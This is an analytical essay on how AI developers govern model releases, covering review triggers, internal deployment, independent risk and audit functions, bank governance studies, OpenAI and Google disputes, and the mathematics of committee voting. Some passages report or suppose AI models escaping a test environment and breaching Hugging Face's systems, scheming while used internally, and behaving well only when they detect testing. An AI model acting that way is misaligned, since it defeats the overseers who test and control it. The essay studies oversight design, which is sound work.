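*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account of Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, adds that he had not told the directors about the India test. It also reports that in the winter of 2022 he told them the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that one director, Helen Toner, later learned it had approved only one. This account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than Campbell's testimony. If it is accurate, the directors were relying on the chief executive to report the committee's approvals instead of receiving its decisions directly.

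The other dispute was about whether a model needed review at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a sworn video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury…* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* cites the New Yorker as identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo, and notes that Jason Kwon headed the legal department at the time.

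Murati's evidence is sworn, but it is one participant's account of a conversation, and it does not establish what Kwon's department had advised. She now runs her own AI company, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*, 2026), so hostility alone does not explain her account well. The jury's rejection of Musk's suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026) is little help in assessing that account, because the case was about OpenAI's change into a for-profit company and the jury did not have to decide which models needed review.

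The two disputes call for different remedies. A developer can prevent another India test by not giving a partner access to a model for public use until the reviewers have approved it. If the partner already runs its own copy, the developer has to rely on the contract. For a case like GPT-4 Turbo, a company can require whoever grants an exemption to send it to the reviewers in writing, with reasons. Murati could then have read the legal department's advice instead of relying on Altman's description of it. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG would decide doubtful cases, which is better than leaving them to lawyers who may know little about the model.

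### Fixed triggers and judgement

A fixed trigger is an event that anyone can check, such as the first time a customer uses a model. A junior employee can point to it, and an auditor can later count the launches that should have gone to review. But any fixed trigger will catch some harmless changes and miss some dangerous ones. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, depends partly on legal thresholds for the amount of computing used in training. A company can't easily dispute that amount once training is over, but giving a model a browser adds risk without increasing it.

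People using judgement can catch changes that nobody anticipated when writing the list, but they usually want to launch, and their mistakes are hard to see. For example, if a company makes 50 changes to its products in a year, five of which need a full review, and the product team recognizes only four of the five, the committee sees four sensible referrals and has no reason to suspect that a fifth is missing. The missed launch may also leave no file to examine afterwards, unlike one that reviewers wrongly approved.

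It seems best to use fixed triggers to start a short review, and judgement to decide how thorough it should be. Anyone could refer other releases for review, but only the reviewers could exempt a release that meets a trigger. The table lists possible triggers for the main types of launch and how a hurried team might avoid them.

| Event | A trigger that is easy to check | How a team could avoid it |
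|---|---|---|
| New model | Any model from a new training run | Presenting it as a version of the old one |
| Capability jump | A set gain on named tests since the last full review | Splitting the gain across several updates |
| New tools | First ability to browse, run code or spend money | Letting a partner add the tool |
| Fine-tuning | First time customers can train the model further | Calling the customers testers |
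| Release of weights | Every release, with no exemptions | Arguing that a small model is harmless |
| Limited test | First user outside the company | Having the partner run the test |
| Internal deployment | First use outside the test environment, or first access to company systems | Describing everyday work as research |

A capability trigger needs to specify which earlier model each update is compared with. Suppose a gain of ten points on a cybersecurity test triggers a review, and a team releases four updates that each add four points. If the team compares each update with the one before, none needs a review, although the model gains sixteen points in total. Comparing each update with the last model that had a full review would trigger a new one at the third update, when the total gain reaches twelve points.

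Long lists of triggers have a serious drawback, because reviewers who receive fifty files a year may start approving them without reading them, including the file for a dangerous launch. OpenAI cited frequent releases as a reason for relying more on automated tests, and the same approach would work here. Automated tests and a one-page form could handle most changes, and reviewers could exempt whole classes of changes in advance, such as new prices or translations of the interface.

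Fixed review dates are useful too, because a model's risk can change without any launch. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It doesn't have to update the report if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This avoids writing a report on a model that is about to be superseded, but if the new launch is delayed, the old report can stay out of date longer than intended.

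### Internal use before launch

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues that the most advanced systems will appear first inside the companies that build them, possibly with fewer safeguards than the public versions and with privileged access to valuable work. The most valuable work is AI research. A model that covertly pursued its own goals, which researchers call scheming, could use that position to gather resources, perhaps even while doing the work of the safety researchers who were supposed to catch it.

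Competition can also lead a company to keep its best model to itself, since a model that speeds up the company's research may be worth more kept private than sold. Stix and colleagues expect some systems to remain internal for as long as they are in use. A rule that requires review only before public release would never apply to those systems.

In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, the harm came even earlier, during testing. Two OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…*). One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. The other was more capable, and OpenAI had not yet decided to release it. Even a review before internal deployment might not have covered that model, because it was being tested, not used by employees for practical work. Axios reports that Anthropic later found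 evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers some internal use, but unevenly. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal deployment. A model that reaches High in biology needs safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, and one that reaches High in AI self-improvement needs only security controls. The last rule is odd, because employees will want to make wide use of a model that can speed up AI research. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment during internal deployment, but criticized the proposed safeguards as inadequate and raised concerns about the thresholds, especially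 for cybersecurity.

The cybersecurity rule has already led to a dispute. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had omitted the required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High in that area. OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction, which it said the model had not demonstrated. The framework uses that phrase when it describes the risk, but does not repeat the condition in its list of required safeguards. The critics' reading is therefore more literal, though OpenAI could reasonably answer that safeguards should match the risk they address. If the condition is meant to limit when the safeguards are required, the list should include it. After the Hugging Face breach, as Nolan reported, the founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog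 group, argued that OpenAI could no longer rely on this answer, because the models had operated independently for days.

Apollo Research proposes that an AI company create an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. They would supervise decisions about internal deployment and enforce the company's safety framework through technical monitoring and human review. Before employees used a system, the company would test it for scheming and prepare a description of its capabilities and safeguards for selected staff and government agencies. Separate usage rules would determine who had access and under what conditions.

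It helps to have both a monitoring team and a board. People who watch a model's activity every day notice details that a board would miss, but they also work alongside the researchers who want wider access and may come to share their priorities. The team would naturally monitor use and halt it in an emergency, while the board would decide when access may expand. Having two bodies would add little if the research director appointed both.

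Researchers would object that they produce new versions of a model constantly and cannot wait for a board to approve each one. The board could instead approve the conditions of use. For example, any version might run in a sealed environment without internet access, but giving it access to the company's own code would need approval, and letting it work overnight without supervision would need a separate approval. Researchers could then work freely within the approved conditions and would wait for the board only when a model gained a new way to cause harm.

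OpenAI has since moved some of its checks to before internal deployment. In September 2026, it argued that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. By November, according to its account of managing frontier risk, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment that used tools and considered training without live internet access the responsible approach. The Next Web reported that the added monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing for the most capable training runs, where OpenAI has made it mandatory. OpenAI's published description of the safety review between research and internal use does not name anyone outside the research organization who must approve that step.

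## Separating risk assessment from the product business

How reviewers treat a launch depends heavily on whom they work for. A tester who reports to the executive responsible for the launch date has a reason to read an ambiguous result generously, and may do so without noticing. Banks and many other large companies therefore keep a separate risk function, whose staff assess risks and challenge risky decisions but are not responsible for sales or launch dates.

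### The three lines model

Most listed companies organize this separation through the three lines model, a division of duties from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association. Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) and argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that they should use it too.

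The people who build and sell the product are the first line. At an AI developer they would include the researchers who train the model, the engineers who write its filters, the product managers, and the executives above them. They remain responsible for managing the risks of what they build. The risk function is the second line, with a head of risk, specialists in biological and cyber threats, compliance lawyers, and testers from outside the product team. It provides expertise the builders lack, and it also monitors and challenges them. Internal audit is the third line. The chief audit executive leads staff who test the company's controls and report to the board, not to management.

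At the invented company with the faulty filter, the product team would build the filter and run the first tests, which might show that it misses one dangerous question in two hundred. The head of risk's testers would then rephrase the questions in ways the product team had not considered, and might find that it misses one in fifty. The head of risk would give the chief executive her own estimate of the residual risk alongside the product team's. Internal audit would have no part in deciding whether to launch the model. Some months later, an auditor would pick ten past launches and check whether the testers received the final version of each model, how many days they had to test it, and whether the directors learned that there were two different failure rates.

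Job titles don't reliably show whether someone belongs in risk assessment or the product business. A safety researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is building part of the product. If she also judges whether the refusals are good enough for release, she is assessing her own work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has members from across the company, so it probably includes both people who build models and people who check them.

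If the risk function were responsible for all risk, product teams would have less reason to build carefully, since any accident would be somebody else's failure. The risk staff would also end up defending safeguards they had designed themselves.

### What makes a risk function independent

After a company moves its risk staff into their own department, the head of risk may still lose her job for giving the chief executive an unwelcome answer. Her reporting line determines who can soften her findings. If she reports to the head of product, he can ask for changes before anyone else reads the draft. Reporting to the chief executive prevents this but leaves her dependent on the person she may have to contradict. A company can instead have her report to the chief executive on daily matters and to a board committee on her findings. However, a chief executive who regards her as the board's informant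 may stop telling her things.

The same committee should have to approve her appointment and removal. The rule needs to cover reassignment, the expiry of her term and the abolition of her post, since each could remove her as effectively as dismissal. OpenAI's framework gives SAG members no such protection. A board could protect someone who is bad at the job, but the committee can reduce that danger by hearing both sides quickly and agreeing to a removal when the complaint is about competence.

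A bonus tied to revenue or launch dates gives the head of risk an incentive to approve releases, and so do shares that she can sell soon after a launch. But paying her much less than the head of product would make it hard to hire someone good, and the rest of the company would conclude that her work matters little. It would be better for the directors to set her pay at a level comparable to the head of product's, and for any shares to vest over several years. She would still gain from the company's success, but less from any particular launch.

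The head of the risk function needs a budget that covers computing as well as salaries. If her testers share chips with the research division, they may have to wait for a training run to finish while the launch date approaches. A minimum allocation that only the board can reduce would prevent the chief executive from weakening the testers by cutting their resources instead of openly overruling them.

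The risk function also needs direct access to the evidence, including the model the company intends to release, the test logs and the records of past incidents. If reviewers get only a summary from the product team, that team decides which risks they consider. The same problem arose among senior executives in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, when Mira Murati had only Sam Altman's word for the legal advice.

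Finally, the head of risk should meet the directors regularly without the chief executive present. If they meet only when she asks, her request amounts to an accusation against the chief executive. A fixed quarterly meeting lets her raise a small worry before it becomes a confrontation.

This separation can make reviewers less useful, because researchers who work with a model every day notice odd behavior that a separate department may learn about weeks later, or never. Risk staff can sit with the research team and attend its meetings, as long as the research director does not write their performance reviews.

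### The case for internal audit

Even an independent head of risk can be wrong, and directors who meet a few times a year will struggle to tell. Schuett's argument starts from this problem. Directors rely on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer reports how large the risk is, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report, since its method may be flawed.

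The method can be flawed in many ways. A company may never have tested for some capability, or its laboratory tests may predict little about how the model behaves in use. The people who develop a model often evaluate it themselves during training. A sufficiently capable model might behave well only because it has recognized that it is being tested. Schuett proposes that auditors examine how the company chooses its tests, try to predict later results from earlier ones, and sit in on discussions of the results to challenge biased interpretations.

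Auditors could also check whether staff follow the company's safety framework. If a framework requires a pause when safeguards are inadequate, everyone involved knows that finding them inadequate would be expensive, and they may comply only superficially. Auditors would not see this from the final report, so Schuett wants them to attend meetings and interview the staff.

He also proposes making internal audit a contact point for whistleblowers, though he admits this is not one of its typical roles. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The auditor could take the matter to the board without sensitive information leaving the company.

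There is little direct evidence for this. Schuett cites studies of other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but those studies concern ordinary corporate risks, which have established methods for checking them. When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee, although he cautioned that he could see only public information.

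*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) addresses the practical questions that Schuett left open. It divides what an audit could cover into three levels, with quite different costs.

| Level | What auditors would check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests and filters work | Fast | High | High |
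| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response, protection of weights | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides, with what information, and how objections reach the board | Slowly | Low | Low |

Governance audits are the obvious first step if the concern is a chief executive who ignores advice. They are cheap, and an auditor needs no expertise in neural networks to find out that a launch went ahead before the head of risk had signed off. But a company can have good paperwork and controls that don't work. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had documented procedures for managing risk but left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

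Gomez and colleagues describe model audits as able to block releases directly. That seems a poor role for internal audit, because an auditor who has cleared a launch cannot easily give the board a detached opinion six months later on whether it should have gone ahead. The risk function can run the tests before launch, and the auditors can repeat a sample of them afterwards.

Timing limits what auditors can do. Other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues estimate that major models are released roughly every 110 days, so about three releases would pass between annual audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, which is too long to help settle a dispute about a release planned for the following week. Continuous auditing, which uses software to check controls as they operate, is faster but expensive to build, and audit teams often lack the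 skills for it. A modest version might still be worthwhile, such as an automatic message to the audit committee whenever a model goes live without the required approvals.

The company must also decide whether its internal auditors should be employees or an outside firm. Employees can work inside its security perimeter and learn how it actually operates, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company must share sensitive information with it, and the firm may also want to sell the company consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favor a mixture, with a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. A young company can also start with an outside firm and change later, as the British bank Monzo did. It outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and did most of it in-house by 2024. An AI developer that recruits auditors from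 its own safety teams would need a cooling-off period before they audit controls they designed.

The auditors' access determines how far their conclusions can be trusted. They can confirm that a rule exists from policies and organization charts, but they need interviews, incident records and sometimes technical logs to find out whether anyone follows it. Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but according to Gomez and colleagues, only audits of actual operations revealed that staff systematically failed to follow them. Access to model weights or security details creates a risk of theft, which a company can reduce with supervised sessions and time limits. If it still refuses access, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

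Schuett accepts that internal audit would slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months. He also acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and frontier AI. A more basic limit is that auditors can only inform the board, so a better report may change nothing if the directors do not want to confront a successful chief executive.

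### Evidence from banks

Banks offer a rare test of some of these ideas, because their risk functions varied in strength when the financial crisis hit them all in 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied just over 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) from 1995 to 2010. They scored each company's risk function on an index that included whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The index also included how often the board's risk committee met and whether its independent members had financial experience.

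The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares during its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies whose risk functions scored higher before the crisis had lower tail risk during it, fewer bad loans and better returns. Over the whole period, a stronger risk function in one year also went with lower tail risk and higher profitability in the next.

Who the chief risk officer reports to also seems to matter. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined 372 US banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly higher stock returns and returns on equity during the crisis, which mostly meant smaller losses, than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Standard measures of good governance, such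 as board independence, had little relation to performance or even a negative one.

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) found something similar about boards in *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, a study of 296 financial firms in 30 countries. Firms with more independent directors had worse stock returns during the crisis. The researchers traced this to those firms raising more new capital, which protected their lenders at the expense of existing shareholders. That may have been the right decision for a bank's creditors, and for taxpayers who might have to rescue it.

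This matters for AI because most victims of a severe accident would be outside the company. Stock returns are a poor measure of whether a risk function protects them, and tail risk in the share price is only slightly better, since it still measures losses to shareholders. The finding on bad loans is probably the most useful because it concerns the quality of the bank's decisions, and it supports having a strong risk function.

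The more serious difficulty is that cautious banks may choose strong risk officers. The officer's rank and high pay would then be results of the bank's caution, and giving the same rank to an officer at a reckless bank would achieve little. Ellul and Yerramilli try to address this by following the same companies over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. This method cannot fully remove the effect of a new chief executive who cuts lending and promotes the risk officer in the same year. A bank about to take more risk could also hire a stronger officer to manage it, which would make risk officers look less useful than they are.

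This evidence gives moderate support for having a senior, well-paid head of risk who reports directly to the board, and very little for relying on independent directors alone. The benefits are less certain for an AI company than for a bank, because banks have long records of which loans went bad, while the head of risk at an AI developer has to assess the risk of disasters that have never happened.

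HBOS, a British bank that needed a rescue in 2008, shows how a risk function can exist but have little influence. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *'An accident waiting to happen'* (2013) that the bank's central risk staff had low status compared with its lending divisions. Successive heads of risk lacked experience in control work and knew that their future careers lay elsewhere in the bank, which gave them a reason not to antagonize the divisions they might join.

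Paul Moore, a former head of regulatory risk at HBOS, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that the chief executive had dismissed him after he warned that the bank was growing too fast, and had replaced him with a sales manager who had no background in risk management. HBOS replied that KPMG had investigated his allegations and found no merit in them. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so its investigation was unlikely to settle the dispute. Even if Moore was right, keeping him might not have saved HBOS, because its largest losses came from corporate lending and his warnings were mostly about its sales culture.

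The Parliamentary Commission later criticized the three lines model itself in *Changing banking for good* (2013). It found that the model had given banks a false sense of security and blurred responsibility, and that risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge people who brought in revenue. Even if the problem was that banks implemented the model badly, companies can do this so easily that an AI developer's announcement that it has adopted the model offers limited reassurance.

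### Disputes at Google and OpenAI

Google's launch of its chatbot Bard in March 2023 is an early AI example of a dispute over who may edit a risk review. Grant and Weise (2023) reported in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* that two Google reviewers had recommended blocking the release. The reporters' sources said the director of the reviewers' team then removed the recommendation from the review and played down the risks. She replied that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to decide whether it should go ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks.

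She gave more detail to Alba and Love (2023) for their Bloomberg article on the same events, *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*. She said that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and then passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, and that the group had approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards.

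She does not deny changing the review, but the two sides disagree about whether her changes weakened it. A company could avoid most of this argument by letting a manager add comments to a review while sending on the original unaltered. Google also had a commercial reason for caution. Schuett recalls that its parent company, Alphabet, had just lost about $100 billion in market value after Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But OpenAI's ChatGPT was already on the market, so delay looked commercially risky as well.

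The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team in July 2026 (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The team was responsible for assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report. A spokesperson said the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

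The two accounts differ less in practice than they seem to. Constantin points out that in both, senior staff in existing teams take responsibility for separate subjects, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. She argues that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. OpenAI could answer that Jain does. Whether the new arrangement is weaker depends on details OpenAI has not explained, especially whether the subject leaders also build models and whom Jain reports to. If a biology specialist works in a research team and the research director sets her bonus, the risk function has partly moved back into the business it checks. Less may have changed if Jain controls the subject leaders' pay and has direct access to the board.

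The team had already had several leaders. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023, and OpenAI moved him to another research role the following year, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later stepped down to return to hands-on technical work. Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and led the team for less than six months before the reorganization. He now works on AI that can improve itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. There is no evidence that OpenAI moved any of them for objecting to a launch. Frequent changes of leadership still weaken a risk function, because a new leader needs time to learn which results to distrust and which executives will listen.

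ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader, had recently left the company, as had several commercial executives. The commercial departures make it harder to interpret the safety changes as a deliberate purge.

The most disputed case came on October 1, 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Balesni studied misalignment and, like Korbak, worked on monitoring chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

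OpenAI's investigation reportedly began after a September article about the design of its Astra model, which was said to perform better while making its reasoning less visible. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company treated the article as a possible leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* says security staff suspected the three researchers of giving an outside safety researcher details of model designs, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their messages to that person to disappear, which could be a sign of concealment, but privacy-conscious people also use the setting for ordinary conversations.

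OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns, and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. The company generally keeps employment matters private and did not describe the breach.

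*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives a separate explanation for each case. Korbak tried to follow policies on working with METR that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. Balesni was coordinating with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor models. Board members and senior executives knew about this, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked for the access to end, but the IT staff failed to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking the Astra story, which they say damaged their own work.

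The researchers have also accused OpenAI of firing them for a different reason. Korbak believes the company fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. He wrote that the only explanation he received was verbal and that it concerned how he communicated with METR but gave no details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that the three lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

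The public evidence is not enough to establish which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and Anthropic's agreement to give METR wide access likewise includes an instruction to employees not to share model architectures. But OpenAI itself investigated people who had criticized it, and has asked everyone to trust the investigation without publishing its central finding. The three researchers also have an obvious interest in having their version believed. None of them is known to have had the right to approve or block a release, so the dismissals are better evidence about how safely staff can challenge the company than about who controls its launches.

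Even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees if they cannot tell what the offense was. A tester who talks to METR as part of her job needs to know which conversations could get her fired. The letter asks OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which the company could do without revealing anything about the three cases.

A week after losing their jobs, Korbak and his colleagues addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and to the SAG. OpenAI did not mention any review by the SSC in its statement. Korbak learned of his dismissal in a meeting with the head of safety, who also manages the leaders of OpenAI's catastrophic-risk work. If the company had needed the SSC's consent before dismissing safety staff, the directors could have seen the evidence from the phones and heard each researcher's answer in private. That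 would have protected OpenAI's secrets just as well as an internal investigation did, and given employees more reason to believe the result.

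## Choosing the members and the voting rule

Even a strong risk function only informs someone else's decision. If a company wants several people to share the release decision, it has to choose who they are and how many must agree. Mathematicians and economists have long studied both questions, mostly for juries and business projects.

### How groups make mistakes

The oldest result is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each member of a group is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority vote is then right more often than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member recognizes an unsafe model 70% of the time, a three-member committee voting by majority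 recognizes it 78% of the time, and an eleven-member committee 92%. When members are more likely to be wrong than right, majority voting makes the decision worse. If pressure to launch has reduced each member's success rate to 40%, a three-member committee is right only 35% of the time, and a larger one even less often.

Condorcet's theorem treats all mistakes alike, but releasing an unsafe model is usually much worse than delaying a safe one. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz distinguished accepting bad projects from rejecting good ones, and argued that an organization's structure affects how individual errors add up. Their two extreme cases were a hierarchy, where every level must approve a project, and a polyarchy, where any one person's approval is enough. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) added committees, which can require any number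 of approvals. The 1988 model assumes that members all want the same outcome, differ only in their judgment, and each report just a yes or a no.

Suppose each of three reviewers approves an unsafe model with probability *a* and refuses a safe one with probability *r*. If all three must agree to a release, an unsafe model gets through only when all three approve it, which has probability *a*³. A safe model gets through with probability (1 − *r*)³, so the group wrongly refuses it with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)³. Under majority rule, an unsafe model gets through if exactly two reviewers approve it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do, so the probability is 3*a*²(1 − *a*) + *a*³. By the same reasoning, the majority refuses a safe model with probability 3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³.

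When at least *k* of *n* reviewers must approve, Sah and Stiglitz calculate the chance of approval by adding the probabilities of exactly *k* approvals, *k* + 1, and so on up to *n*. The probability of exactly *j* approvals is C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n* and *p* is the chance that any one reviewer approves. For an unsafe model, *p* equals *a*. For a safe model, *p* equals 1 − *r*, and the chance of a wrong refusal is one minus the total.

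### A worked example

Suppose each reviewer at the invented company approves an unsafe model with probability 0.3 and refuses a safe one with probability 0.1. The table shows the error rates under several voting rules and the number of mistakes the company would make over 1,000 candidate models, 100 of them unsafe.

| Who must approve | Unsafe models approved | Safe models refused | Wrong releases per 1,000 | Wrong refusals per 1,000 |
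|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, deciding alone | 30% | 10% | 30 | 90 |
| Any one of three | 65.7% | 0.1% | 65.7 | 0.9 |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 2.8% | 21.6 | 25.2 |
| All three | 2.7% | 27.1% | 2.7 | 243.9 |
| Five of six | 1.1% | 11.4% | 1.1 | 102.8 |

If the reviewers are independent, a majority of three makes fewer wrong releases and fewer wrong refusals than one person, so the only arguments for a single reviewer are speed, cost and clear responsibility. Whether to require unanimity depends on how much more harmful a wrong release is than a wrong refusal. Compared with one person, unanimity prevents 27.3 wrong releases and causes 153.9 more wrong refusals, so it is better only if a wrong release is more than about 5.6 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. Compared with a majority, it prevents 18.9 wrong releases and causes 218.7 more wrong refusals, so a wrong release would have to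 be more than about 11.6 times as harmful.

The second threshold also follows from a general condition in Sah and Stiglitz. Unanimity is the best rule for a group of *n* when the cost ratio times the ratio of unsafe to safe candidates exceeds ((1 − *r*)/*a*)^(*n* − 1) × *r*/(1 − *a*). With the numbers above, this expression is about 1.29. There is one unsafe model for every nine safe ones, so the cost ratio must exceed nine times 1.29.

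If 30% of candidate models are unsafe, unanimity beats a majority once a wrong release is three times as bad as a wrong refusal, but if only 1% are unsafe, it must be about 127 times as bad. A company whose models are becoming more dangerous therefore has a reason to require more agreement. Better reviewers weaken the case for unanimity because a majority then makes few mistakes that unanimity could prevent. If improved tests cut each reviewer's chance of approving an unsafe model from 30% to 10%, the threshold for preferring unanimity rises from 11.6 to 81 times.

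The cost ratio is hard to estimate. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the company $1 billion in lost sales and a severe accident would cause $100 billion in damage. If one in fifty wrong releases leads to such an accident, a wrong release costs $2 billion on average, and a majority vote is better than unanimity. If one in five does, the average is $20 billion, and unanimity is better. The company would bear the full $1 billion cost of a wrong refusal but would probably pay for only part of the accident. A chief executive who counts only the company's own losses will therefore choose too weak a rule, which is a good reason for someone outside management to choose it.

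A committee of six that needs five approvals is less likely to release an unsafe model or block a safe one than a committee of three that must be unanimous, because more people contribute information and one mistaken refusal can't block a safe model. A company worried about both mistakes should consider a larger committee before a stricter rule. But it would have to find six people who can interpret the evidence and whose mistakes are independent.

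### When the reviewers follow the executive

So far the example has assumed full independence, which is unlikely among colleagues who use the same test results and have the same employer. Suppose instead that in half of all decisions the three reviewers adopt the chief executive's view, and that he is wrong as often as each of them is. The group then approves 30% of unsafe models in those decisions and 2.7% in the rest. The average is about 16.4%, six times the original rate, even though all three reviewers still have to approve every release.

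Adding reviewers does not solve this. A group of ten who must all agree would still approve about 15% of unsafe models, because a group of any size would repeat the executive's mistakes half the time. It would also refuse 38% of safe models. Two fully independent reviewers who must both agree would do better than three who follow the executive half the time. The two would approve only 9% of unsafe models and refuse 19% of safe ones, almost the same refusal rate for safe models as the three.

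The result depends on the reviewers giving way together, as they might at a meeting where the chief executive speaks first. If each gave way half the time, but separately from the others, three reviewers who must all agree would approve about 8.5% of unsafe models. Commercial pressure probably affects everyone at once, shortly before an important launch, so the higher figure seems more realistic. A chief executive under pressure may also be a worse judge than his reviewers. If he approves 60% of unsafe models, the group approves 31%, slightly more than one independent reviewer deciding alone. The reviewers' independence therefore matters at least as much as the number of people who must approve a release.

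### Objections to requiring unanimity

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) challenges the assumption that people vote according to their own evidence. In its model of a jury, each juror considers when their vote would change the verdict. If conviction must be unanimous, a vote to acquit changes the verdict only when everyone else votes to convict, and in that case the defendant is probably guilty. A juror may therefore vote to convict even when their own evidence points to innocence. As a result, requiring unanimity can lead to many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may even convict more innocent people.

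A reviewer can reason in the same way about a launch. Suppose the head of risk is one of three reviewers who must all approve a release, and the model has failed her tests. On that evidence alone, it has a 44% chance of being unsafe. But her refusal changes the outcome only if the other two approve, and if both do so after testing the model independently, the probability falls to 8%. She might reasonably decide that her result was a false alarm. If all three reason like this before they know how the others will vote, the company could release a model that failed every reviewer's tests.

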